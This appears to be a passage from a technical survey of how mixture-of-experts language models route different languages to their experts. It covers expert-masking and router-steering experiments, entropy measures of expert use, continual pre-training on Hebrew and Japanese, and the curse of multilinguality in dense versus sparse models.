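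The results suggest that the model uses much the same middle-layer experts when it solves a problem in English, Chinese or Spanish. But all three languages have plenty of training text, and the comparison of weights used only problems that the model solved in all three. The results therefore don't show whether text in a language that the model handles badly reaches those experts too.

### Masking exclusive experts

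Chen and colleagues tested what the exclusive experts do by switching them off. To mask an expert, they set its score to minus one billion so that the router never selected it. The next-best expert ran instead, so each token still used eight experts. They masked a language's exclusive experts in five early, five middle or five late layers of Qwen3 and tested the model on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in several languages. The table gives accuracy in percent after masking each language's own exclusive experts.

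| Language | No masking | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 48.0 | 20.4 |
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 84.0 | 72.4 |
| Chinese | 90.0 | 84.4 | 90.0 | 87.6 |
| German | 88.8 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| English | 92.8 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.4 |

Masking in the early layers nearly eliminated correct answers in Swahili but hardly affected German. The model's written reasoning shows that it often misread the problem, for example by distorting one of the conditions. The late-layer figures are less certain than the others because a second table in the paper gives different values, 30.4 for Swahili and 76.4 for Bengali. The loss for Swahili is large in both versions.

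Masking in the late layers mainly changed the language of the answer. The share of answers to German prompts that were in German fell from 86.0% to 12.4%, although accuracy did not fall. For French, the share fell from 88.0% to 3.6%. English was unaffected. The same thing happened when the team asked the model just to repeat a text in its original language. The late exclusive experts therefore seem to keep the output in the right language, and without them the model often switches to a language that dominated its training.

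Masking exclusive experts in the middle layers had little effect, but those layers had few to mask, so the small loss is weak evidence about how important the middle layers are. Swahili's 6.8-point drop is 17 of the 250 problems and could partly be chance. German also has fewer exclusive experts than Swahili, so masking removed less of the network for German. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of experts for each language.

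The label "exclusive" is misleading for the weaker languages. Masking Bengali's early experts also cut Swahili accuracy from 54.8% to 34.4%, and masking Swahili's early experts cut Bengali accuracy from 84.8% to 72.8%. The two languages are unrelated and use different scripts, but both may depend on a small group of experts that process rare word fragments. Masking the early experts of English, German or Chinese also lowered Swahili accuracy by 6 to 7 points, so Swahili seems sensitive to any change in the early layers.

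### Steering the router

Masking shows that some languages depend on particular experts, but not whether a language would do better with different ones. Bandarkar and colleagues tested this by pushing other languages toward English task experts. Their method, called steering, changes the router's scores while the model runs, without retraining it.

The milder version of the method adds a fraction of the scores' spread:

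$$a_i' = a_i + \lambda \, s$$

Here $a_i$ is the original score of a selected expert and $s$ is the standard deviation of all the scores in the layer for that token. For mathematics on Qwen3, the team used $\lambda = 0.5$ and applied the change to 22 experts in layers 8 to 35. A selected expert that narrowly missed the top eight now displaces another, but one that scored far below the top eight still does not run. The stronger version, which the team used for mathematics on gpt-oss-20b, moves the selected experts to the top of the ranking for every token, but the router still chooses most of the experts in each layer as before.

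The next table compares the average over ten languages on MGSM with the English score before steering.

| Model | English | Other languages before | Other languages after | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95.2 | 76.4 | 78.0 | 8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 89.6 | 68.9 | 71.5 | 13% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 88.0 | 57.5 | 58.9 | 4% |

On medical questions, the average gains were smaller, between 0.7 and 1.0 points. Bandarkar and colleagues report that the improvement is statistically significant when they consider all the languages together. English MGSM scores fell slightly in all three models, so the improvement probably does not come from a general boost to mathematics. This is evidence that misrouting itself reduces accuracy somewhat.

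For the languages that are furthest behind, the effect of steering is small compared with the gap. Qwen3 solved 48.4% of the problems in Swahili and 95.2% in English, a gap of almost 47 points, and steering raised the Swahili score by 3.2 points. Bengali gained 2.0 points in the main results, less than half the 4.8-point rise that the paper's introduction gives as an example. Thai lost 4.4 points. The largest gain for a single language was 9.6 points, for Swahili on gpt-oss-20b. In Telugu, where Phi-3.5-MoE solved 4.0% of the problems, steering added one correct answer out of 250.

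Chen and colleagues used a different rule on Qwen3, raising the scores of shared experts in proportion to how strongly each was associated with English or Chinese. On the easiest part of PolyMath, another set of mathematics problems, steering toward English experts raised the average over six languages from 80.8% to 82.7%. Swahili rose from 52.8% to 60.0%, while Japanese and German did not change. Steering toward Chinese experts raised the average by 0.7 points.

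These averages depend heavily on Swahili. PolyMath has 125 problems per language at each level, so one problem is worth 0.8 points. Without Swahili, the average gain from English steering is also 0.8 points, or one more correct answer per language. Chen and colleagues also infer that steering works best between related languages, partly because Japanese gained from Chinese steering but not from English, though that gain was a single problem. They reported results for the steering strength that worked best, which may also have inflated the gains.

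Deng and colleagues tested Bandarkar and colleagues' steering method on three older models, six languages and three kinds of task. Average accuracy rose from 26.9% to 27.1% in OLMoE, from 42.3% to 42.4% in Qwen1.5-MoE and from 46.1% to 46.4% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. These models are much weaker than Qwen3, and steering cannot give a model skills it lacks. Still, the larger gains seem to depend on the model and careful tuning. Training the router to follow English more closely helped these models more than steering did.

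### Why steering fails outside the middle layers

Bandarkar and colleagues found that which layers they steered mattered more than how strongly they steered them. Accuracy fell when they steered even slightly beyond the middle layers. Chen and colleagues saw average losses of 1.2 points when they steered the early layers and 1.1 points when they steered the late ones.

The masking results suggest why. When steering brings in one expert, it displaces another. In the early layers, the displaced expert may help combine fragments of Swahili words into a form the later layers can use. In the late layers, it may keep the answer in Swahili. An English mathematics expert cannot do either. High divergence in these layers is therefore often useful, and forcing all languages through the same experts in every layer would make the model worse.

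In the middle layers, the text has largely lost its language-specific form, so an expert trained on English mathematics can also process a Swahili problem. Steering still has to be precise there. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at a steering strength of about 0.022 and fell sharply above 0.026. Bandarkar and colleagues found that random changes to the routing usually did harm.

### Divergence as a symptom of poor understanding

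Divergence and low accuracy could also be correlated because poor encoding of the input causes both. If the early layers encode the meaning of a Swahili sentence poorly, the middle layers receive a different vector from the one they receive for the same sentence in English. The router then selects different experts because its input is different, and correcting its selection would do little to recover the lost meaning.

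Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, give a mathematical basis for this view. If $R$ is the router's weight matrix and two tokens have the vectors $x$ and $x'$, the difference between their scores has an upper limit:

$$\lVert Rx - Rx' \rVert \le \lVert R \rVert \, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

$\lVert R \rVert$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Similar vectors must therefore get similar scores, and experts can specialise only to the extent that the vectors already differ. Wang and colleagues confirmed this relationship in five MoE models, though not with translated text. Different vectors can also get similar scores, because the router is insensitive to some differences. Two sentences may therefore reach the same experts even if the model interprets only one of them correctly, so low divergence does not prove that it interprets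 both correctly.

In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the accuracy gap between languages comes from a failure to understand the question. They gave the model each problem in its original language but began the model's reasoning with a correct English translation. On the easiest PolyMath problems, Qwen3-4B's accuracy in Swahili rose from 29.3% to 88.0%. Qwen3-4B is a dense model with no router, so a large gap between languages can arise without misrouting.

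The same intervention helped gpt-oss-20b, which is an MoE model. Without the translation, its average accuracy across ten languages was 91% of its accuracy in its best language on the easiest problems and 92% on the hardest. With the translation, these figures rose to 94% and 98%, closing about a third of the gap on the easiest problems and three quarters on the hardest. Steering closed 13% of the gap for this model on MGSM, although the two tests are not directly comparable.

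The translation experiment cannot fully separate understanding from routing in an MoE model. The translation adds English tokens, which go to the experts that English normally uses, and Kang and colleagues did not measure the routing. Experts in the early layers also help the model understand a sentence, as the misread problems in the masking experiment show. Poor routing there could cause the poor understanding that later appears as divergence in the middle layers.

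Steering probably underestimates how much misrouting in the middle layers hurts performance, since it changes only a few of the experts that run. But translation produces much larger gains than steering, which suggests that most of the middle-layer divergence is a symptom of poor comprehension, and that sending a Swahili problem to the right mathematics experts helps little if the model has not understood it.

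## Whether some languages use fewer experts

Qwen3-30B-A3B spreads Hebrew and Japanese text over fewer experts than English text, and the difference is largest in the last layers. This seems to be a sign that a language was rare in the training text. The evidence that it limits what the model can do is much weaker, because extra training in a language both widens its use of the experts and teaches the model more about the language.

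### Measuring breadth

To measure how widely a text spreads over a layer's experts, researchers count how often each expert runs and calculate its share of the total, $p_i$. Usage entropy summarises these shares in bits:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

With 128 experts, the entropy is highest when all of them run equally often, at log₂ 128 = 7 bits. Qwen3 runs eight experts for each token, so the entropy is lowest when every token uses the same eight, at 3 bits. The effective number of experts, $2^H$, is the number of equally used experts that would produce an entropy of $H$ bits. It is 128 at 7 bits, about 45 at 5.5 bits and 32 at 5 bits.

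The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how unequally the experts share the work. With the counts sorted from the smallest, $c_1$, to the largest, $c_N$, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (2i - N - 1)\, c_i}{N \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i}$$

It is 0 when all experts run equally often and approaches 1 when a single expert does nearly all the computation. The table gives both measures for a layer with four experts.

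| Shares of the work, in percent | Entropy, in bits | Effective number of experts | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0, 33, 33, 33 | 1.58 | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| 10, 10, 20, 60 | 1.57 | 3.0 | 0.40 |
| 0, 0, 50, 50 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.50 |

A layer with one idle expert and a layer with one overloaded expert can have almost the same entropy, but the layer with the overloaded expert has a higher Gini coefficient.

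Usage entropy differs from the router's uncertainty about a single token, which some studies also call routing entropy. If a router sends nouns to expert 1 and verbs to expert 2 with probability 1, the entropy for each token is zero, but the usage entropy of a text with equal numbers of nouns and verbs is 1 bit.

### Hebrew and English

Bar Joseph and colleagues measured usage entropy in the base versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Nano. They ran parallel Hebrew and English passages from TED talks, along with sentences from FLORES-200, through each model separately and recorded which experts it used.

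In most of Qwen3's 48 layers, entropy was between about 5.0 and 5.5 bits for both languages, equivalent to using 32 to 45 of the 128 experts equally. English entropy was usually higher in these layers, but by at most about half a bit. In the last layers, Hebrew entropy dropped sharply to well below English. The Gini coefficient for Hebrew also rose sharply there, but this adds little evidence because both measures use the same counts.

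Nemotron spread both languages more widely across its experts, but its entropy varied more from layer to layer. Only 23 of its 52 layers contain experts. The rest are attention and Mamba-2 layers, and Bar Joseph and colleagues suggest that these intervening layers make the routing less steady. Hebrew entropy dropped in Nemotron's last expert layers too.

The kind of text may matter more than the language in most layers. Qwen3's balancing loss pushes the whole training mix toward an even load, which would be close to 7 bits. English TED talks reached only about 5.5 bits. Restricting English to one kind of text therefore probably narrows its use of the experts by more than the half-bit gap between English and Hebrew.

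The same study also counted how many experts lean toward one language. If $h_i$ and $e_i$ are the average weights that the router gives expert $i$ on Hebrew and English tokens, the expert's language specificity index is

$$\text{index}_i = \frac{h_i - e_i}{h_i + e_i}$$

An expert leans toward Hebrew if the index is above 0.1 and toward English if it is below −0.1. This threshold is low, since a weight 23% higher in one language is enough to pass it. In Qwen3, 44 experts leaned toward English, 28 toward Hebrew and 56 toward neither. In Nemotron, 16 leaned toward English, 18 toward Hebrew and 94 toward neither.

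These counts are only a rough index, because Bar Joseph and colleagues averaged together the experts that have the same number in different layers. Expert 17 in layer 1 and expert 17 in layer 40 are unrelated networks, and Qwen3 has 6,144 experts in all, 128 per layer. The excess of English-leaning experts may also result from the low Hebrew entropy. Each language's weights add up to the same total, so if Hebrew text puts more weight on a few experts, the others get less, and many of them will appear to lean toward English.

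### Japanese and other languages

Narrowing in the last layers also occurs in Japanese. When Bar Joseph and colleagues repeated the Hebrew measurements on Qwen3 with Japanese versions of the same texts, entropy stayed fairly stable through the middle layers and then dropped sharply. They attribute the shared pattern to scarce training text, because Hebrew and Japanese are unrelated and differ in script, grammar and writing direction.

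Chen and colleagues measured usage entropy in Qwen3 on ten languages. It was highest for English and Chinese, somewhat lower for a group of six that includes German, French and Japanese, and much lower for Swahili and Bengali, the two that Qwen3 handles worst. This ordering supports the link with training text. With no experts masked, Qwen3 solved 85.6% of the MGSM mathematics problems in Japanese, against 92.8% in English and 54.8% in Swahili. The range of experts used for a language can therefore narrow sharply in the last layers while the model still handles that language fairly well.

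Bandarkar and colleagues measured the router's uncertainty about each token in four MoE models. Uncertainty fell from layer to layer in every language, but faster in languages other than English. In OLMoE, it dropped steeply in the final layer for those languages. Lower uncertainty alone would not show that a language uses fewer experts, because a router can have low uncertainty about every token and still send different tokens to different experts.

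The team therefore also compared tokens with each other. They drew 500 random pairs of tokens from each text and, for each pair, divided the number of experts that both tokens used by the number that at least one used. In Phi-3.5-MoE, which runs two experts per token, a pair scores 0 if the tokens share no expert, 1/3 if they share one and 1 if they share both. Tokens generally shared more of their experts in languages other than English, especially in the last layers, and shared the most in the languages with the least training text.

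Languages that use few experts may share them with many other languages. Khandelwal and colleagues found that in the original OLMoE, which was trained almost entirely on English, languages other than English used few experts in the middle and later layers, and mostly the same ones. In effect, the model had one group of experts for English and a smaller group for the other languages.

### Effects of continual pre-training

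Continual pre-training is further training of a finished base model on large amounts of new text. Bar Joseph and colleagues applied it to both models, using a mix of about 60% Hebrew and 40% English. They also examined Swallow, a version of Qwen3 that another team had trained further on Japanese. The table gives the number of experts that lean toward each language and the average benchmark score in Hebrew or Japanese. The Hebrew and Japanese averages cover different tests, so only the change within each pair of rows is meaningful.

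| Model and language | Training | Toward Hebrew or Japanese | Toward English | Neutral | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, Hebrew | Base | 28 | 44 | 56 | 61.85 |
| | Continual pre-training | 22 | 19 | 87 | 62.70 |
| Nemotron, Hebrew | Base | 18 | 16 | 94 | 65.61 |
| | Continual pre-training | 0 | 1 | 127 | 68.00 |
| Qwen3, Japanese | Base | 25 | 36 | 67 | 59.83 |
| | Continual pre-training | 23 | 20 | 85 | 61.54 |

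Hebrew entropy rose in nearly all layers of both models. The drop in the last layers largely disappeared in Nemotron and became smaller in Qwen3, where the Japanese version kept its entropy stable through the last layers. Routing also became more similar between languages. In Nemotron, the average cosine similarity between Hebrew and English expert use rose from 0.818 to 0.957, where 1 means identical proportions.

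After the training, Hebrew spread across more experts than English in most layers of both models. The balancing loss may explain much of this reversal. To spread the load evenly in a batch that is 60% Hebrew, Hebrew must use at least 77 of the 128 experts, while English needs only 52. Bar Joseph and colleagues tried three strengths of the balancing loss. When they switched it off, the routing stayed closer to the original model's. They chose a strength of 0.002 because the commonly used 0.02 made the loss spike early in training. Hebrew's wider spread therefore results at least partly from the balancing loss itself, and would not by itself show that the model had learned more Hebrew.

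The original difference can persist even after training on a balanced mix. After Khandelwal and colleagues retrained OLMoE on their even mix of seven languages, entropy for the six languages other than English moved toward the English level but did not quite reach it. The model improved greatly on grammar tests in those six languages but much less on reading comprehension.

### Benchmark gains by task

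Bar Joseph and colleagues attribute the benchmark gains to broader routing, and suggest that Qwen3 gained less than Nemotron because some narrowing remained in its last layers. The scores on individual tasks give this interpretation little support. Nemotron's score on Israeli Trivia rose from 58.14 to 72.10, while its average on the other five tasks barely changed, from 67.10 to 67.12. The new Hebrew text probably contained many of the facts needed to answer the trivia questions.

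Qwen3's use of experts for Hebrew also broadened, but its trivia score fell from 60.97 to 58.07. The model gained 7.3 points in translation and 5.5 in question answering, and lost 6.9 on SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. In Japanese, scores improved on five of seven tasks. The largest gains, 6.3 points each, were in translation from English and on JamC-QA, which tests knowledge specific to Japan. Scores on two common-sense tests fell by 3.3 and 4.0 points.

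### Supervised fine-tuning alone

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with good answers, usually with far less text than continual pre-training. Bar Joseph and colleagues examined two models fine-tuned this way without continual pre-training first. In the Hebrew version of Nemotron, fine-tuning removed the drop in the last layers and left 123 of 128 experts neutral, though entropy stayed lower than after continual pre-training. In Shisa, a Japanese version of Qwen3, entropy rose modestly in the middle layers and ended at the same low level as in the base model.

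Average scores changed little, from 64.40 to 65.60 in Hebrew and from 75.93 to 76.38 in Japanese, but individual test scores rose and fell by much more. In Hebrew, the school mathematics score rose from 60 to 72, while the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 70 to 52. In Japanese, the score on science questions rose by 8.5 points and the mathematics score fell by 9.3.

Bar Joseph and colleagues attribute these swings to narrowing that fine-tuning had failed to correct. That could be true of Shisa, but their measurements show that the Hebrew model no longer narrowed in its last layers, and its scores swung at least as much. The choice of fine-tuning examples is a simpler explanation. The Japanese comparison between the two kinds of training is also uncertain because different teams made Swallow and Shisa with different data.

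### Narrow use as specialisation

Low entropy could reduce the effective capacity available for Hebrew, but it does not reduce the arithmetic, because each Hebrew token gets eight experts in every layer of Qwen3 however few experts Hebrew uses overall. In a layer where Hebrew uses the equivalent of 32 experts, it draws on about 150 million stored parameters, while a language that uses the equivalent of 45 draws on about 210 million. If writing good Hebrew takes many different skills in the output layers, fewer experts might not hold them all.

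But a narrow set of experts can also be well suited to the text it processes. When Qiu and colleagues loosened the balancing loss so that each subject could concentrate in fewer experts, their models improved. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 48.1 to 54.3. In a smaller model, balancing the load over eight sequences instead of two helped more than running six routed experts per token instead of four. Which experts process a token can therefore matter more than how many do. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), the bias method of balancing used in DeepSeek-V3 also leads to strong specialisation by subject, so such concentration is normal in current models.

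Entropy also varies within a language. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports that test items on grammar used the fewest experts in every layer of a bilingual model, while items on syntax used the most or tied for the most. These differences probably reflect the kind of processing the items need.

The comparison with mathematics is limited because mathematics experts train on plenty of text and Hebrew experts do not. A few experts with little relevant training could still be a bottleneck. When Chen and colleagues masked the experts exclusive to Swahili in the last layers, Swahili accuracy fell steeply, so it depends on these experts. The experiment does not show whether having more of them would help.

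### Repeated word fragments

The tokenizer alone could also lower entropy. If it splits Hebrew words into letters and short fragments, a few dozen tokens make up much of the text. Since routing often depends little on context, repeated tokens largely go to the same experts. At the extreme, a text with only four distinct tokens, each with its own fixed set of eight experts, could use at most 32 experts, so its entropy could not exceed 5 bits however well the model performed on it.

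This effect could be strongest in the last layers, where the model prepares to predict the next token. If that token is usually one of a few letters, the last layers produce fewer distinct outputs. Khandelwal and colleagues found a link between shared vocabulary and last-layer routing, which fits this explanation.

Bar Joseph and colleagues planned four checks on their results:

- comparing the gap between languages with the variation between passages
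- splitting one language into two halves and treating them as different languages
- counting tokens per character and per word in each language
- recounting the leaning experts with thresholds from 0.05 to 0.20

The paper's entropy charts include bands of one standard deviation, but its main text reports no results from the split halves, the token counts or the other thresholds. The paper also lists tokenization among the things that future work should control for. Its description of the sample is inconsistent, because 1,300 passages of 250 to 350 words would contain at least 325,000 words per language, but it reports only 100,000 to 160,000 tokens. Either amount is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain a large gap, but a large sample cannot rule out an effect of the tokenizer.

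The drop in Nemotron's last layers largely disappeared after continual pre-training, which is some evidence that the tokenizer was not the only cause. Continual pre-training normally leaves the tokenizer unchanged, so the tokenizer would have split Hebrew into the same fragments before and after. This splitting may still account for part of the original gap.

### Gains in models without a router

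Models without experts also improve when they train on more Hebrew. In *Dicta-LM 3.0*, Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues (2026) trained three such models further on about 100 billion tokens of Hebrew and 30 billion of English, then tested them on the same six-task Hebrew leaderboard that Bar Joseph's team used. The table shows these three models' gains beside those of the two MoE models.

| Model | Experts | Average before | Average after | Gain | Gain on Israeli Trivia |
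|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | No | 66.0 | 72.5 | 6.5 | 24.2 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | No | 53.7 | 66.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | No | 43.3 | 51.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Yes | 65.61 | 68.00 | 2.39 | 13.96 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Yes | 61.85 | 62.70 | 0.85 | −2.90 |

All three models without experts gained more on average than either MoE model. Two of them also gained more on Israeli Trivia, the task that accounts for all of Nemotron-3-Nano's improvement. None of the three has a router, so better routing cannot explain their gains, and new text alone is enough to produce improvements of this size.

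The teams used different training text and their models started from different levels, so the table does not show that MoE models learn Hebrew less well. The scoring may also differ, because Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 55.4 on translation before training and 62.7 after, while none of the 20 models in the leaderboard listing that Shmidman and colleagues reproduce scores above 37.2.

Isolating the effect of routing would require training two copies of a model on the same Hebrew text and letting the routing broaden in only one. Bar Joseph and colleagues came close by switching off the balancing loss. They report that the model then adapted less effectively to the new text, but their benchmark tables do not include that version.

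## Whether sparse models treat languages less equally than dense ones

Few experiments compare dense and sparse models language by language. In the most thorough one, experts greatly reduced the drawbacks of adding languages, and languages with little training text benefited at least as much as others. But in some older translation models, extra experts made translation worse for the smallest languages until researchers changed how the models were trained.

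Sparse models could plausibly treat languages either more or less equally than dense ones. An MoE model has more parameters, so languages have less need to compete for them, and a smaller language can also use a larger one's experts. *Towards Democratizing LLMs* reports such sharing in versions of OLMoE trained further on many languages, especially between languages with the same script. But a dense model applies all its parameters to every Swahili token, while an MoE router may skip the experts that learned most from English, as Chen and colleagues suspect.

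### The curse of multilinguality

Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, coined the term "curse of multilinguality" for the eventual decline in performance as a model of fixed size is trained on more languages. They trained dense models on 7 to 100 languages and tested whether the models could tell if one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages helped, especially for languages with little text, because the model could apply what it learned from similar languages with more text. Beyond that, accuracy fell in all languages. The average was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. Widening the network allowed a 30-language model to match the 7-language one, but widening it further was not enough for a 100-language model to do so.

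The curse of multilinguality does not affect all languages equally. Chang, Arnett and colleagues trained over 10,000 small dense models covering 252 languages (*When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, 2023). For languages with little text, adding a moderate amount of text in other languages helped as much as increasing their own text by up to 33%. For languages with plenty of text, adding other languages consistently hurt performance, in some cases as much as removing over 85% of their own text would have. Relieving the curse could therefore help languages with plenty of text most and widen the gap between them and languages with little.

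Larger dense models show a milder effect. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) estimates that to cover four times as many languages just as well, a model must be 1.4 times as large and train on 2.74 times as much text in total. This is about a third less text per language, because training on one language also improves the model in others.

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found almost no curse of multilinguality in dense models with 3 billion parameters. They kept the amount of English text fixed and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages appeared in their natural proportions, the English loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen English text, stayed at 2.678. In those proportions, the added languages make up so little of the text that they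 can hardly affect how well the model learns the others. When the team gave rare languages a larger share, the English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707. They attribute the rise to limited capacity and noisy text in the rare languages, rather than to the number of languages.

The curse of multilinguality may not be inevitable in theory. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity a model needs to represent languages well can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of languages, though it still finds a curse in practice.

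### Adding languages to models with 1 to 32 experts

Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, tested whether adding experts weakens the curse. They trained 64 models, one for each combination of four sizes (93 to 590 million active parameters), four numbers of experts per layer (1, 4, 16 and 32) and four sets of languages (1, 12, 50 and 200). A model with one expert is dense. The sparse models run one expert per token, so adding experts increases the stored parameters but hardly changes the amount of computation per token.

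If two models train on the same total amount of text, the one with more languages trains on less of each. The team therefore compared models after they had processed the same number of tokens in a given language. English makes up 19.4% of the 12-language mix and 5.7% of the 200-language mix, so a model reaches 1 billion English tokens after processing 5.2 billion tokens of the first mix or 17.6 billion of the second. The table shows how much higher the loss on the original 12 languages is when a model trains on 200 languages instead of 12, averaged over the four model sizes.

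| Experts per layer | Increase in loss | Stored parameters at the largest size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 0.0796 | 0.6 billion |
| 4 | 0.0648 | 1.5 billion |
| 16 | 0.0321 | 5.0 billion |
| 32 | 0.0135 | 9.7 billion |

An increase in loss of 0.0796 means that the dense model typically gives the correct next token a probability about 8% lower. With 32 experts, the increase in loss is 83% smaller, and the probability is about 1% lower.

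The direction of this result stayed the same in these tests, but its size varied. With three random seeds at one model size, the reductions were 84%, 83% and 66%. With other choices of the 12 languages, they ranged from 77% to 93%. On translated test sentences from two other collections, experts reduced the increase by 20% to 62%, although those comparisons kept the total amount of text equal, not the amount per language.

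The effect also depends on how long the models train. In the largest models, training on 200 languages at first lowered the loss for the original 12 and raised it only later. Models with 32 experts reached this turning point after about 2.7 times as much computation. The longest runs in the grid used 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of Qwen3's training text, so experts may postpone much of the curse rather than remove it.

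The models did not achieve these gains by consistently giving each language its own experts. Dag and colleagues measured how much a token's language reveals about which expert processes it. In models with 32 experts, increasing the number of languages from 12 to 200 raised this measure at one model size and lowered it at three. Routing was usually most similar across languages in the middle layers, as it is in larger models.

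### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. Dag and colleagues start from this one:

$$L_t = L_{\infty,t} + \text{size term} + \text{text term}$$

$$\text{size term} = A_t \, K^{\phi(E)} \, \frac{E^{\delta}}{N^{\alpha(E)}}, \qquad \text{text term} = B_t \, K^{\psi(E)} \, \frac{E^{\omega}}{D_t^{\beta(E)}}$$

$L_t$ is the loss in language $t$, $E$ the number of experts per layer, $K$ the number of languages and $D_t$ the number of training tokens in language $t$. $N$ here is the number of active parameters. $L_{\infty,t}$ is the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The size term comes from the model's limited size and the text term from the limited amount of text. $A_t$ and $B_t$ differ between languages, and the exponents marked $(E)$ can change with the number of experts.

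The factor $K^{\phi}$ represents competition between languages, and $K^{\psi}$ represents transfer between them. In the dense models of Longpre and colleagues, $\phi$ was 0.11 and $\psi$ was −0.04. With these values, increasing the number of languages from 12 to 200 multiplies the size term by 1.36 and the text term by 0.89. If the size term is 0.40, it rises by about 0.15. If adding experts has already reduced it to 0.20, it rises by about 0.07. More experts can therefore reduce how much additional languages raise the size term, even if $\phi$ stays the same.

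The final version of the law keeps $\phi$ and $\psi$ fixed. In it, the benefit of a larger model depends on the number of languages, the benefit of more text depends on the size of the model, and repeated passes over the same text count for less. The team tested it on models left out of the fit, such as all those with 32 experts. Its typical error was 0.033, 28% lower than that of the best existing law they adapted. That error is larger than the 0.0135 increase with 32 experts, so the evidence for the 83% reduction comes from comparing the trained models directly. For a larger model, with 1.15 billion active and 21 billion stored parameters, the typical error was 0.17.

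### Languages with little training text

Dag and colleagues grouped languages by resource level to see whether low-resource languages also benefit from more experts. In the models trained on 200 languages, going from 1 to 32 experts lowered the loss by 0.196 for high-resource, 0.201 for medium-resource and 0.218 for low-resource languages. The next table shows how the loss for languages in the 50-language set changed when the model was trained on 200 languages instead of 50. It leaves out eight languages that the team did not classify.

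| Resource level | Languages | Change in dense models | Change with 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | +0.046 | +0.006 |
| Medium | 6 | +0.023 | −0.015 |
| Low | 16 | +0.022 | −0.018 |

In the dense models, high-resource languages lost about twice as much as low-resource ones, which fits the earlier finding that the curse of multilinguality affects large languages most. Adding experts to the model improved the result by about 0.04 in all three groups, so by this measure the sparse models performed better than the dense ones without treating languages less equally.

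Lower loss did not improve task performance evenly. Experts raised grammar scores more in models trained on 200 languages than in those trained on 12, but they helped less with 200 languages on two tests of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. The models are also too small for some tests to be informative. On Belebele's reading questions, the largest models trained on 12 languages scored about 30%, while guessing would score 25%.

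### Overfitting in translation models

Translation researchers had problems with small languages several years earlier. In 2022 Meta released NLLB-200, a family of models that translate between 202 languages. According to *Memory-efficient NLLB-200* (2022), the largest is an MoE model with 54.5 billion parameters and 128 experts in each MoE layer. A dense version with 3.3 billion parameters has the same architecture without the experts.

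*Fixing MoE Over-Fitting on Low-Resource Languages in Multilingual Machine Translation* (Elbayad, Sun and Bhosale, 2022) reports a controlled comparison at Meta, with 53 languages, between a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters and a sparse version of it with 64 experts per MoE layer. The table gives scores on chrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. "Very low" covers languages with fewer than 100,000 publicly available pairs of translated sentences. Dropout means randomly switching off parts of the network during training.

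| Translation | Dense | Sparse | Dense, with dropout | Sparse, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From English, all | 43.3 | 43.3 | 43.7 | 44.3 |
| From English, very low | 31.6 | 29.7 | 33.1 | 32.5 |
| Into English, all | 53.5 | 52.9 | 54.4 | 54.4 |
| Into English, very low | 46.5 | 43.7 | 47.9 | 47.7 |

Without dropout, the sparse model was 1.9 and 2.8 points worse than the dense one for the smallest languages because it overfitted. It memorised its few examples in those languages and got worse at translating new sentences. This happened with English to Kongo, a language of Central Africa, but not with English to French. In *Sparse MoE with Language-Guided Routing for Multilingual Machine Translation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) saw the same contrast in another sparse model. Its predictions for English to Northern Sami got worse after 20,000 training steps, while those for English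 to Chinese kept improving.

Dropout removed most of the sparse model's disadvantage. When Elbayad and colleagues also hid the outputs of some experts at random during training, the sparse model scored 33.4 and 48.3 for the smallest languages, slightly above the dense model with dropout. The problem therefore came largely from how they trained the model, and using experts did not have to worsen results for small languages.

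The amount of training text mattered more than the choice between dense and sparse. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper that introduced NLLB-200, tested a dense model with and without training on sentence pairs collected automatically from the web. Adding these pairs raised scores for the smallest languages from 28.1 to 34.0 when translating from English and from 36.7 to 46.1 when translating into English.

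Overfitting is probably less severe in general language models, because they can learn from ordinary text instead of translated pairs. In the study by Dag and colleagues, low-resource languages gained the most from experts. But longer training repeats text more often. In the team's larger run of 69 billion tokens, the model trained on the text of 137 of the 200 languages more than four times.

### What an average hides

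A model's average quality across languages can stay the same while it gets worse at most of them. For example, if its loss falls by 0.08 on one language and rises by 0.02 on each of four others, the average does not change.

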